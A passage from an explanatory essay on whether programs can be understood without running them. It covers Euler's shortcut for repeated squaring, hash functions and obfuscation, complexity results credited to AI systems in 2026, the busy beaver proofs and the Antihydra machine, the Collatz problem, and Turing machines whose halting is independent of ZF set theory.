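This prediction is exact but not very informative. From a random start, there are soon no entirely black blocks, and the coarse description doesn't record the irregular detail that continues. A coarse description helps only if it keeps what somebody wants to know. Zwirn notes that the technique seems not to work on Rule 30 at all.

### A shortcut for people who know the factors

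Whether someone can avoid running a program may depend on what they know. This code starts with 2 and squares it ten times. After each squaring, it divides by 35 and keeps only the remainder.

```python
x = 2
for i in range(10):
    x = x*x % 35
```

The values are 4, 16, 11, 16, 11, 16, 11, 16, 11 and 16. The loop has computed $2^{2^{10}}$, or $2^{1024}$, modulo 35. Somebody who knows that $35=5\times7$ can use a theorem of Leonhard Euler, which implies that $2^{(5-1)(7-1)}=2^{24}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 35. Multiplying by $2^{24}$ therefore changes nothing, and we can subtract 24 from the exponent as often as we like. Since $1024=42\times24+16$, the answer is the remainder of $2^{16}=65{,}536$, which is 16. (It is a coincidence that the reduced exponent is also 16.)

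With such a small number, anyone would notice the values repeating. With a product of two secret primes hundreds of digits long, the sequence normally takes far too long to repeat, and nobody knows how to skip the squarings without the factors. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings. Rivest knew the factors, so he could find the answer with a few thousand multiplications. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer who didn't know them, solved it in 2019 after running his computer for about three and a half years.

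Zwirn and Delahaye's definition doesn't capture Fabrot's difficulty because it depends only on whether a faster machine exists. One does, with the factors built into it, even if nobody knows what they are. But what people can understand depends on whether anybody can find that machine.

### Code that is meant to be hard to understand

Cryptographers put such gaps in knowledge to use. A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, in a way that is meant to be easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The widely used SHA-256 repeats a short series of shifts, additions and comparisons of bits 64 times for each block of input, and returns 256 bits. Changing one letter of the input changes about half of them. A programmer can read the whole method in an afternoon. Now consider this function:

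```python
def door(word):
    if sha256(word) == TARGET:
        return "open"
    return "closed"
```

We can quickly find out what `door` does with any word we try. But if somebody else chose `TARGET`, we can't tell which word opens the door, or even whether one exists. The best published method is little better than trying words, which would take about $2^{256}$ attempts. So a program can be easy to run on any given input and still have a property that nobody can work out by reading it.

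Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is hard to reverse, and older hash functions have turned out to be weaker than their designers hoped. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found two inputs that produce the same output under MD5, which was then widely used. A proof that reversing some family of hash functions always takes too long would also prove that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though proposed solutions are easy to check.

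A hash function can hide a password, but program obfuscation aims to hide how a whole program works. Companies have long made their code harder to copy by replacing meaningful names and tangling the order of the steps, which slows readers down without stopping them. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues studied a much stronger kind, in which the obfuscated code would reveal nothing that someone couldn't learn by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. They proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Their counterexample is roughly as follows, where `a`, `b` and `secret` are long random numbers.

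```
f(x):
    if x equals a: return b
    if x is a program and x(a) equals b: return secret
    return 0
```

Someone who can only try inputs has practically no chance of guessing `a` or `b`, and will see only zeros. But anyone who has the code of any working version of the program, however scrambled, can give `f` that code as input. The code returns `b` when given `a`, so `f` returns the secret.

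Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, now called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which one an obfuscated version came from. The obfuscated version then hides as much as any equivalent program of that length could. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this, assuming that four mathematical problems are hard. Their method was far too slow for practical use, but if all four assumptions are true, it is plausible that somebody could write a program whose purpose no reader could recover.

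In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) doubts that all such assumptions will survive now that AI systems have become superhuman mathematicians. He wrote in late November that it would be "astonishing" luck if every cryptographic protocol in current use survived intact. He also knew that AI companies were about to publish a major advance in breaking codes, though it would not immediately endanger systems in use.

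### Beliefs that fell in 2026

Computer scientists have been wrong about shortcuts before. Around 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two $n$-digit numbers always takes about $n^2$ steps, as the method taught in schools does. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student who heard this at a seminar, found within a week a method that takes about $n^{1.58}$. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reduced this to $n\log n$, which many thought was the limit. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer steps.

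| Task | Common belief before 2026 | What AI systems proved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two $n$-digit numbers | $n\log n$ steps is the best possible | Slightly fewer are enough |
| Find the frequencies in $n$ samples of a signal (the Fourier transform) | $n\log n$ operations is the best possible | About $n\sqrt{\log n}$ are enough, and no fewer will do in the standard model |
| Decide whether $n$ yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them | The time grows exponentially with $n$ | It can grow more slowly |
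| Multiply two $n\times n$ matrices (square tables of numbers) | A little over $n^2$ operations will turn out to be enough | About $n^{2.25}$ are enough, and no lower power will do if a program only does arithmetic on the entries |

The belief about yes-or-no choices was called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and many other claims that problems are hard relied on it. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson wrote that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% because OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the hypothesis.

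Matrix multiplication surprised people in the opposite direction, because the shortcut many of them expected doesn't exist. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many of his colleagues had been extremely confident the exponent would turn out to be 2. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, recounts that Google DeepMind brought it down to about 2.371 in August, OpenAI reached 2.25 in October, and OpenAI proved in November that 2.25 is optimal. The blogger had expected to start believing in 2.25 if nobody improved on it for a few weeks, and hadn't considered that somebody might prove it.

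A shortcut can also become available before anyone understands it. The multiplication algorithm was part of a release of 372 results, and the next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that humans seemed to have understood hardly any of the proofs yet.

### A short definition with no fast evaluation

In November 2026, Anthropic proved that a very short program for computing the permanent of a matrix has no fast equivalent of a certain broad kind. OpenAI proved the same result later that day.

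```python
def permanent(rows):
    if not rows:
        return 1
    first, rest = rows[0], rows[1:]
    return sum(first[j] * permanent([r[:j] + r[j+1:] for r in rest])
               for j in range(len(first)))
```

The function multiplies each number in the top row by the permanent of the matrix left after deleting that number's row and column, then adds the results. It returns 450 for the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), which Gil (2026) works through in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and each entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

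If we alternately add and subtract the results instead of always adding them, the same code computes the determinant, which for this matrix is 0. Run as written, either version goes through $n!$ products, or about $2.4\times10^{18}$ for a matrix with 20 rows. But there is a faster way to compute the determinant. Adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change it, so we can turn all the numbers below the diagonal into zeros and then multiply the numbers on the diagonal. This takes a few thousand operations for 20 rows. The shortcut doesn't work for the permanent, because adding a multiple of one row to another can change it. The best known methods for the permanent take about $2^n$ steps, or tens of millions of operations for 20 rows.

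In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. His conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, concerns algebraic circuits, which start from the matrix entries and fixed constants, add and multiply them, and can reuse any intermediate result. Anthropic proved that such a circuit needs at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ operations for some constant $c$, and OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic's bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of $n$, such as $n^{10}$. Both proofs end with a diagonalisation, the same general kind of argument that uses `contrary` to show that `halts` cannot always be right, and both come with versions for the proof assistant Lean.

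The bound rules out a method that is fast for all sizes, but we can learn little from it about matrices that anybody would use. We don't know $c$, but if it were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the bound for a matrix with a million rows would be only about $n^{2.7}$. It would exceed $n^{10}$ only for matrices with more than $2^{1000}$ rows. The best known methods take $2^n$ steps, which is still far above this bound.

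It is easy to find whether the permanent of a matrix of whole numbers is odd or even. Adding and subtracting a whole number have the same effect on whether a total is odd or even, so the permanent is odd exactly when the determinant is. In the example, the permanent (450) and the determinant (0) are both even. We can therefore find the last binary digit of the permanent even for an enormous matrix, although no circuit of polynomial size can compute the whole permanent.

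The proof raised Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP to 96%, but it didn't settle the question. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers, which can also work on the individual binary digits of a number. Nobody has shown that a program using those digits couldn't compute the permanent quickly.

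## How short can a program be and still resist every known analysis?

The function `permanent` takes six lines of Python, and Rule 30 takes two. But lines of Python are a poor measure of length, because one line can call any amount of other people's code. Turing machines avoid this problem because everything a machine does is in its rule table. There are only finitely many tables with a given number of states, so we can ask about all of them at once. People have now determined whether each machine with five states and two symbols halts when started on a blank tape. They haven't done this for six states, and some of the remaining machines seem to be out of reach of current mathematics.

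### The busy beaver game

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a competition between Turing machines. The busy beaver is the machine that runs longest among all two-symbol machines with $n$ states that eventually halt from a blank tape. The number of steps it takes is the busy beaver number, BB($n$). The first four busy beaver numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

No program can compute BB($n$) for every $n$. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any given machine halts. For a machine with $n$ states, we would compute BB($n$) and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never halt. But the halting theorem rules out any such method. The same argument works with any number larger than BB($n$), so no program can compute an upper limit for every $n$ either.

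In fact, BB($n$) eventually overtakes every function that a program can compute. Let $f$ be such a function, and suppose it never decreases. Some machine with a fixed number of states, say $c$, takes a number already on its tape, doubles it, works out $f$ of the result, and then runs for more than that many steps before halting. Another $m$ states are enough to write the number $m$ on the tape first. Together these make a machine with $m+c$ states that halts after more than $f(2m)$ steps. Once $m$ is at least $c$, $2m$ is at least $m+c$, so

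$$\mathrm{BB}(m+c) > f(2m) \ge f(m+c).$$

BB($n$) is therefore larger than $f(n)$ for every $n$ from $2c$ onwards. This holds whether $f(n)$ is $2^n$, a tower of $n$ exponents, or any other function that a program can compute.

People can still find individual values.

### Settling every five-state machine

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this number was BB(5) meant showing that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online group that the graduate student Tristan Stérin founded in 2022, completed the proof in 2024.

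A five-state table has ten entries, and each entry either halts the machine or gives one of 20 instructions, so there are $21^{10}$ possible tables, or about 16.7 trillion. The group didn't have to examine most of them, because many differ only in entries that the machine never uses. Their program starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry. It then makes one copy for each way to fill in that entry, and continues running each one. When copies differ only in the names of their states, it keeps just one of them. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

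The group ran these through a series of deciders, programs that try to prove whether a machine halts. Each decider works on some class of machines and returns "unknown" for the rest. Blanchard and colleagues give the number of machines that each method settled:

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Short runs that halt or begin to repeat | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets built from short strings of symbols | 6,005,142 |
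| Closed sets built from repeated blocks of symbols | 6,577 |
| Closed sets described by finite automata | 40 |
| Longer runs that halt | 183 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

Of the 48,379,894 machines that halt, all but 12,459 do so within about 130 steps. Most of the machines that never halt soon repeat themselves. Some return to the same configuration, and many more repeat a pattern further along the tape, like the machine that prints 0101 forever. To detect the second kind, a decider looks for a sequence of states and symbols that occurs twice in a row. If the head starts both times at the furthest square it has reached in one direction, there is only blank tape ahead, so the sequence will repeat forever.

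Most of the remaining deciders look for a closed set of configurations. A closed set contains the starting configuration and no halting ones, and a step from any configuration in the set leads to a configuration in the set. A machine with a closed set therefore never halts. The proof about `largest` used the same reasoning.

The set can include configurations that the machine never reaches, which makes the method practical. One decider records only the few symbols nearest the head and a list of short strings that have appeared further out on each side. When the head moves and brings a new symbol into view, the decider tries every symbol that the list allows. There are only finitely many short strings, so the list eventually stops growing. If none of the combinations halts, the machine runs forever. If one does, the decider returns "unknown", because the real machine may never reach that combination.

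All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed their own proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, runs irregularly for about $5.4\times10^{51}$ steps and then repeats a pattern of 8,468,569,863 steps forever, moving along the tape each time. A computer that ran a billion steps per second would need more than $10^{35}$ years to reach the repetition. The group found the repetition by working out rules that cover huge numbers of steps at once.

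### A proof that nobody has to read in full

Earlier attempts on busy beaver numbers had been hard for others to check. When Allen Brady proved in 1983 that BB(4) is 107, he went through the last machines on long printouts and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, wrote a program that left only 43 five-state machines unsettled. The program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, and others struggled to confirm its results. The 13 machines that later needed individual proofs were all either among his 43 or among those he reported solving by hand.

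The final BB(5) proof is in Coq, now called Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal argument. A pseudonymous contributor, mxdys, assembled it from two years of the group's work and added several new methods. Coq generates the 181 million machines, proves that the deciders are correct, and runs the deciders on them, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. The proof has 27,274 lines, plus about 10,000 from an earlier project. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only the 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions.

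BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the group's monthly newsletter, reports that Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate most of the proof into Lean, a different proof assistant, and that the last missing part followed on 25 July. An error in Coq is therefore unlikely to have produced a false result.

### Forty-seven million steps in one loop

Here is the complete rule table of the five-state busy beaver.

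| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

The table gives little hint of what the machine does. But in 1993 the mathematician Pascal Michel proved that it carries out a short calculation, which Measuring in Reflection's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* describes. In Python it looks like this:

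```python
def champion():
    x = 0
    while x % 3 != 2:
        if x % 3 == 0:
            x = (5*x + 18) // 3
        else:
            x = (5*x + 22) // 3
    return x
```

On the tape, $x$ is the length of an unbroken row of 1s just to the right of the head. $x$ takes the values 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last one leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the machine halts after 14 replacements.

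We can also calculate the running time without running the machine. If $k$ is $x/3$ rounded down, a replacement takes $5k^2+19k+15$ machine steps when the remainder is 0 and $5k^2+25k+27$ when it is 1, and the final stage takes $6k+12$. The first replacement takes 15 steps and the last takes 30,196,527. The 15 stages take exactly 47,176,870 steps in total. The longest-running five-state program therefore has a shortcut that anyone with a pocket calculator can follow in a few minutes.

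A third of all whole numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so we might expect a loop like this to stop after about three checks. If the remainders were random, the chance of 14 replacements in a row would be $(2/3)^{14}$, or about 1 in 290. But this machine is the winner among 48 million that halt, so an unusual run isn't surprising.

### Six states

Nobody knows BB(6), but it is far too large to write in the usual way. Multiplication is repeated addition, and raising to a power is repeated multiplication. Repeated powers make a tower, written with two arrows. For example, $10\uparrow\uparrow3$ is a tower of three 10s:

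$$10\uparrow\uparrow3 = 10^{10^{10}},$$

which is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. As Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* explains, $10\uparrow\uparrow4$ already has far more digits than the universe has atoms. The lower bound in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, slightly rounded down, is

$$\mathrm{BB}(6) > 10\uparrow\uparrow(10\uparrow\uparrow(10\uparrow\uparrow8)).$$

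The innermost brackets contain a tower of eight 10s. Its value is the height of a second tower, whose value is the height of a third. BB(6) is larger than the value of the third tower.

The bound comes from a machine that mxdys found in June 2025. Nobody can run it to the end, but mxdys proved in Coq that it halts. As with the five-state champion, people find rules that each cover an enormous number of steps and apply them. For an earlier record holder, they had to divide numbers far too large to write out by 3 and find the remainders. They did this with Euler's theorem, which also gives a shortcut for repeated squaring. So a very long run doesn't make a program impossible to analyse.

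BB(6) is still unknown because of the holdouts, the six-state machines that no decider or human proof has shown to halt or to run forever. The same kind of trimming as for five states leaves about 33 billion six-state machines to consider. On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list had 1,303 holdouts, or 608 if we count equivalent machines only once. All of them have run for at least ten trillion steps without halting.

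AI has sped up this work considerably. The number of holdouts, counting equivalent machines once, fell from 964 on 8 September to 797 on 30 September, and the September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that progress to AI solvers. The number fell by another 189 in October. BusyBeaverWiki reports that AI systems have played a much larger part in work on the last thousand or so holdouts than they did in the BB(5) proof, both finding solutions and turning them into formal proofs.

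But settling most of the machines on the list doesn't determine BB(6), because a single unsettled machine might run longer than the current record holder and then halt. Blanchard and colleagues predicted in 2025 that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6). They said they were keeping up a tradition, since they had just disproved the same prediction about BB(5).

### Antihydra

The best-known holdout is Antihydra, which mxdys reported in June 2024. Its rule table is only slightly larger than the five-state champion's.

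| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move right, go to A |
| B | write 0, move left, go to C | write 1, move left, go to E |
| C | write 1, move left, go to D | write 1, move left, go to C |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 0, move left, go to B |
| E | write 1, move left, go to F | write 1, move right, go to E |
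| F | halt | write 0, move right, go to A |

Each of the 12 entries is one of 25 possibilities, so 56 bits are enough to specify the whole table, fewer than the 72 bits that the word "Antihydra" takes in an ordinary text file.

A contributor called Racheline soon found the calculation behind the table, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives the proof. In Python:

```python
def antihydra():
    n, counter = 8, 0
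    while counter >= 0:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            counter = counter + 2
        else:
            counter = counter - 1
        n = 3*n // 2
    return n
```

On each pass, the counter goes up by 2 if $n$ is even and down by 1 if $n$ is odd. Then $n$ grows by half, rounded down. The machine halts if the counter ever falls below 0, which happens if there have been more than twice as many odd values as even ones.

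| $n$ | Odd or even | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | even | 2 |
| 12 | even | 4 |
| 18 | even | 6 |
| 27 | odd | 5 |
| 40 | even | 7 |
| 60 | even | 9 |
| 90 | even | 11 |

The Turing machine stores both numbers as rows of 1s. At the start of each pass, its tape holds a row whose length equals the counter, then a 0, then a row of $n-4$ 1s. It takes 4,841 steps to reach $n=90$.

We don't know whether Antihydra's loop ever ends, even though we know exactly what it does and a programmer can memorize it in a minute.

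### Why it almost certainly runs forever

The values of $n$ seem to be odd or even at random, like coin tosses, and there is a good reason to expect this. The remainder when $n$ is divided by 8 determines whether $n$ and the next two values are odd or even, and each of the eight possible remainders gives a different pattern. For example, 90 leaves a remainder of 2, which gives even, odd, even, and the values are 90, 135 and 202. In the same way, the remainder on division by $2^t$ determines the pattern for $t$ passes, and each of the $2^t$ patterns occurs for exactly one remainder. If we chose a starting number at random from a suitable range, the first $t$ results would be exactly like fair coin tosses.

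Suppose, then, that the counter goes up by 2 or down by 1 with equal probability. Let $P(c)$ be the chance that it ever reaches −1 when it is now at $c$. After one toss it is at $c+2$ or $c-1$, so

$$P(c)=\tfrac12P(c+2)+\tfrac12P(c-1).$$

If we try $P(c)=r^c$, this becomes $r^3-2r+1=0$, which factorises as

$$(r-1)(r^2+r-1)=0.$$

The solutions are 1, about 0.618 and about −1.618. The general solution is a mixture of these three powers. The counter rises by half a unit per toss on average, so the chance of reaching −1 must shrink towards zero when $c$ is large. Only the solution 0.618, which is $(\sqrt5-1)/2$, behaves like this. Since $P(-1)$ has to be 1,

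$$P(c)=\left(\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\right)^{c+1}.$$

At the start, the counter is 0 and the formula gives a 62% chance of halting. After the seven passes in the table above, the counter is 11 and the chance is about 1 in 320. People have now simulated $2^{38}$ passes, about 275 billion, and the counter is above $2^{37}$. The estimated chance of halting from there is less than 1 in $10^{28{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

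They got this far with a partial shortcut. If $n=2^tq+r$, then the value $t$ passes later is $3^tq$ plus the value $r$ reaches after $t$ passes. Starting from 90, which is $8\times11+2$, the value three passes later is $27\times11+6=303$, because 2 becomes 3, then 4, then 6. The mathematician Greg Kuperberg wrote a program that uses this shortcut repeatedly, together with fast multiplication, to advance billions of passes in large jumps. $n$ now has about 48 billion digits, and the Turing machine itself would have taken a number of steps with about 97 billion digits to get there.

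### Why this is not a proof

Mathematicians call this reasoning a heuristic argument because it gives an estimate based on the assumption that no unknown structure interferes. John Conway coined the word "probviously" for statements that seem obvious from such an argument but that nobody can prove.

Antihydra is deterministic. It starts with $n=8$, and every later value follows from that. The theorem about random starting numbers allows exceptions, and it doesn't establish whether 8 is one of them. The number 1 is an exception, because multiplying it by 3/2 and rounding down gives 1 again, so $n$ stays odd forever. If the loop started with $n=1$ and the counter at 1,000, the formula would give a chance of halting of about $10^{-209}$, yet the loop would halt after 1,001 passes. Starting from 8, $n$ can't get stuck this way because it keeps growing, but a proof that Antihydra never halts would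 also have to rule out every subtler regularity that could make it halt.

Blanchard and colleagues warn that a poor probabilistic model once predicted that a machine would halt with probability 1, and people later proved that the machine never halts.

Running Antihydra for longer could confirm that it halts, but cannot by itself confirm that it runs forever. If we knew BB(6), we could run Antihydra for that many steps and know whether it halts. But nobody can find BB(6) without first settling that question, and there would be far too many steps to run anyway.

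Antihydra runs forever if, at every point, at least a third of the values so far are even. The proportion has stayed close to a half, but nobody can prove that it never falls below a third. A proof wouldn't need to show that the values behave like coin tosses in every respect.

After $t$ passes, $n$ is $K(3/2)^t$ rounded down, plus 1, where $K$ is a constant of about 7.864. To use this formula to find whether a distant value is odd or even, we would need an enormous number of digits of $K$, and the only known way to get them is to run the loop. Other questions about powers of 3/2 are also hard. In 1968 the mathematician Kurt Mahler asked whether there is a positive number $z$ for which the part of $z(3/2)^t$ after the decimal point is below a half for every $t$. BusyBeaverWiki describes this as a long-standing open question closely related to Antihydra.

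Antihydra is one of about 20 six-state cryptids, small machines whose halting depends on a mathematical problem that people believe is very hard. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* acknowledges that the definition is partly a matter of opinion. Probability arguments suggest that nine of the cryptids on the BB(6) page run forever and ten halt, though nobody can run those ten long enough to see them halt. The remaining one seems to have a 40% chance of halting. The machine behind `meet` behaves just as irregularly, but it is on a separate list because nobody has linked it to a known problem.

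Even fewer states are enough if the machine has more symbols. The cryptid Bigfoot has three states and three symbols, and the cryptid Hydra has two states and five symbols. Hydra updates $n$ by the same formula as Antihydra, but it starts from 3 and halts if it ever produces more than twice as many even values as odd ones.

### The Collatz problem

People often compare Antihydra to a problem that the mathematician Lothar Collatz devised in 1937. We start with any positive whole number. If it is even, we halve it, and if it is odd, we multiply it by 3 and add 1. We then repeat this with each result. From 7 we get 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. According to Measuring in Reflection, people have checked every number up to at least $2\times10^{21}$.

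There is a heuristic argument here too that the numbers should shrink in the long run. An odd number always leads to an even one, which is then halved, so the two steps together multiply the number by about 3/2. An even number is halved. If these two cases are equally common, one of each multiplies the number by about 3/4. If we multiply odd numbers by 5 instead of 3, the same calculation gives 5/4, and the numbers should usually grow. Starting from 7, they appear to grow without limit, but nobody has proved this for 7 or any other starting number.

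This version with 5 resembles Antihydra more closely than the original does. In the Collatz problem, if a starting number reaches 1, we can show that it does by following it there. The difficulty is to cover infinitely many starting numbers at once. Antihydra has only one starting number, but we have to show that something never happens to it. A proof of either would therefore not automatically settle the other, and it is wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that Antihydra encodes the Collatz conjecture. Still, both seem hard for similar reasons, and a method that worked on one might well help with the other.

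The full Collatz conjecture doesn't translate directly into a question about whether one machine halts. A machine could test every starting number and halt if it found one that returned to itself without passing through 1, but it could never detect that a starting number grew forever. A weaker conjecture is that the only cycle is the one through 1. In October 2026, Charlie Reams published a 14-state machine that halts exactly if that weaker conjecture is false.

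Both problems seem to remain open despite the recent wave of AI proofs. BusyBeaverWiki still listed Antihydra as unsolved in late October 2026. Evans (2026) treats the Collatz problem as open in *Collatz’s Fiendish Conjecture*, a newspaper column of 26 November. On 1 December, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested on a mathematics forum that the Collatz conjecture might be the hardest open conjecture that is easy to explain.

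In 2019 Terence Tao proved that almost all starting numbers, in a certain technical sense, eventually fall below any limit that grows with the starting number, however slowly. In September 2026 ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematics, published a Lean-checked proof, credited to Lech Mazur, that a positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly. Each starting number $n$ in this group takes at most $10.46\ln n$ steps, or about 145 for a number near a million. Neither result rules out a starting number that never reaches 1, and one such number would make the conjecture false.

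A cryptid can stop being one when somebody solves the problem behind it. In 1965 James Randels described a machine with fewer than 400 states that would halt only if Fermat's Last Theorem was false, and Andrew Wiles's 1994 proof of the theorem showed that it never halts. In October 2026 Google DeepMind published a 95-state machine that halts exactly if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is false. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis with the help of Claude models (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Anyone who accepts that DeepMind's machine works as intended can now conclude, without tracing its steps, that it runs forever.

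## Can a program's behaviour be beyond proof?

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the behaviour of DeepMind's 95-state machine. Some machines a little over twice that size have behaviour that cannot be proved in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation for mathematics. ZF is a list of axioms about sets, or collections, from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows.

### A program that looks for a contradiction

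A formal proof in ZF is a finite text in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A computer can check whether a text is a proof, so it can also go through every possible text in order of length and pick out the proofs. This program does that, and stops if it finds a proof of a contradiction.

```python
def search():
    for proof in all_zf_proofs():
        if conclusion(proof) == "0 = 1":
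            return
```

If ZF is inconsistent, every statement has a proof in it, including 0 = 1, and `search` eventually halts. If ZF is consistent, `search` runs forever. In his second incompleteness theorem, Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of axioms can't prove its own consistency if a computer can list the axioms and they cover basic arithmetic. So if ZF is consistent, it can't prove that `search` runs forever. Aaronson explains this in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*.

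We can see why Gödel's theorem holds by looking at a variant of `contrary`, the program that does the opposite of whatever an analyser predicts.

```python
def stubborn():
    for proof in all_zf_proofs():
        if conclusion(proof) == "stubborn never halts":
            return
```

Suppose ZF proves that `stubborn` never halts. Then `stubborn` eventually finds that proof and halts. But ZF can then also prove that `stubborn` halts, because a complete record of a finite run is a proof, so ZF would be inconsistent. Therefore, if ZF is consistent, it contains no proof that `stubborn` never halts, and `stubborn` runs forever because it never finds one.

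That argument is ordinary mathematics, and ZF can reproduce it, though showing this in detail is laborious. ZF therefore proves that if ZF is consistent, `stubborn` never halts. If ZF could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that `stubborn` never halts, which a consistent ZF can't do.

If ZF is consistent, `search` never halts. Consistency alone does not rule out a proof in ZF that it does halt, because a consistent system can still prove some false statements about halting. If ZF proves no such statements, as most mathematicians believe, then it can neither prove nor refute that `search` halts, which makes the question independent of ZF.

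Suppose we turn `search` into a Turing machine with $k$ states. If ZF could prove the value of BB($k$), or of any later busy beaver number, we could use that number as a time limit and prove in ZF that the machine never halts. So ZF can't prove any of these values, which include all but finitely many busy beaver numbers.

### From 7,910 states to 215

This argument doesn't establish how large $k$ has to be. In 2016 Adam Yedidia, an MIT student working with Aaronson, built a machine with 7,910 states. They estimated that programming the search for a contradiction directly would take millions of states. Their machine instead looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs (networks of points and lines) by the logician Harvey Friedman, a search that is much easier to program. To save more states, the machine first writes a compact program on its tape, then runs it using an interpreter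 of about 4,000 states. Every entry in a rule table names the next state, and picking one state out of thousands takes about 13 bits, so a state can hold several bits of the program instead of one.

Friedman's statement came at a price. He had not published a proof that it is independent of ZF, and the argument that the machine runs forever assumed the consistency of a stronger theory. Later the same month, Stefan O'Rear had a machine of 748 states that looks for a contradiction in set theory itself. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records since, of which these are the main ones:

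| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

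Wade saved some states by leaving out the axiom that forbids sets from containing themselves. ZF without that axiom is consistent exactly if ZF is, so whether the machine halts still depends on whether ZF is consistent.

The record stood for 14 months, then was broken four times in 11 days. BusyBeaverWiki credits ChatGPT with helping to find two of the four new machines, and Claude with helping to formalise the last three in Rocq. The formal proofs may be the more important contribution, because a mistake in a table with hundreds of states is easy to make and hard to spot, and a machine with one might not be searching ZF at all.

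The first busy beaver number whose value can't be proved in ZF is therefore somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). The lower bound comes from the BB(5) proof, which was written in Rocq. Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF, so a Rocq proof might not carry over, but according to BusyBeaverWiki this one uses no technique that ZF lacks. Adding the axiom of choice, as many mathematicians do, would not change the range. Aaronson has conjectured that the first unprovable value comes no later than BB(20). The upper bound may well keep falling, but raising the lower bound even to BB(7) would require finding BB(6), and so determining whether Antihydra halts.

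### Beyond which axioms?

People designed the 215-state machine to search the consequences of ZF set theory for 0 = 1, so we know exactly what it does and why. Most mathematicians are also confident that it never halts, since about a century of work has turned up no contradiction in ZF. But ZF contains no proof that the machine halts or that it runs forever.

A stronger theory may prove that the machine runs forever. The simplest is ZF with "ZF is consistent" as an extra axiom, which gives a proof almost at once, though it won't convince anyone who already had doubts. Set theorists also study axioms asserting that certain enormous infinite sets exist, and many of these imply that ZF is consistent. But each stronger theory, if consistent, also has a machine whose behaviour it can't settle. In February 2026 Matthew House built one with 493 states for a theory that adds the axiom of choice and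 one of these large-set axioms to ZF. As with analysers, no single machine is beyond every theory, so a program can be called "provably incomprehensible" only relative to a particular set of axioms.

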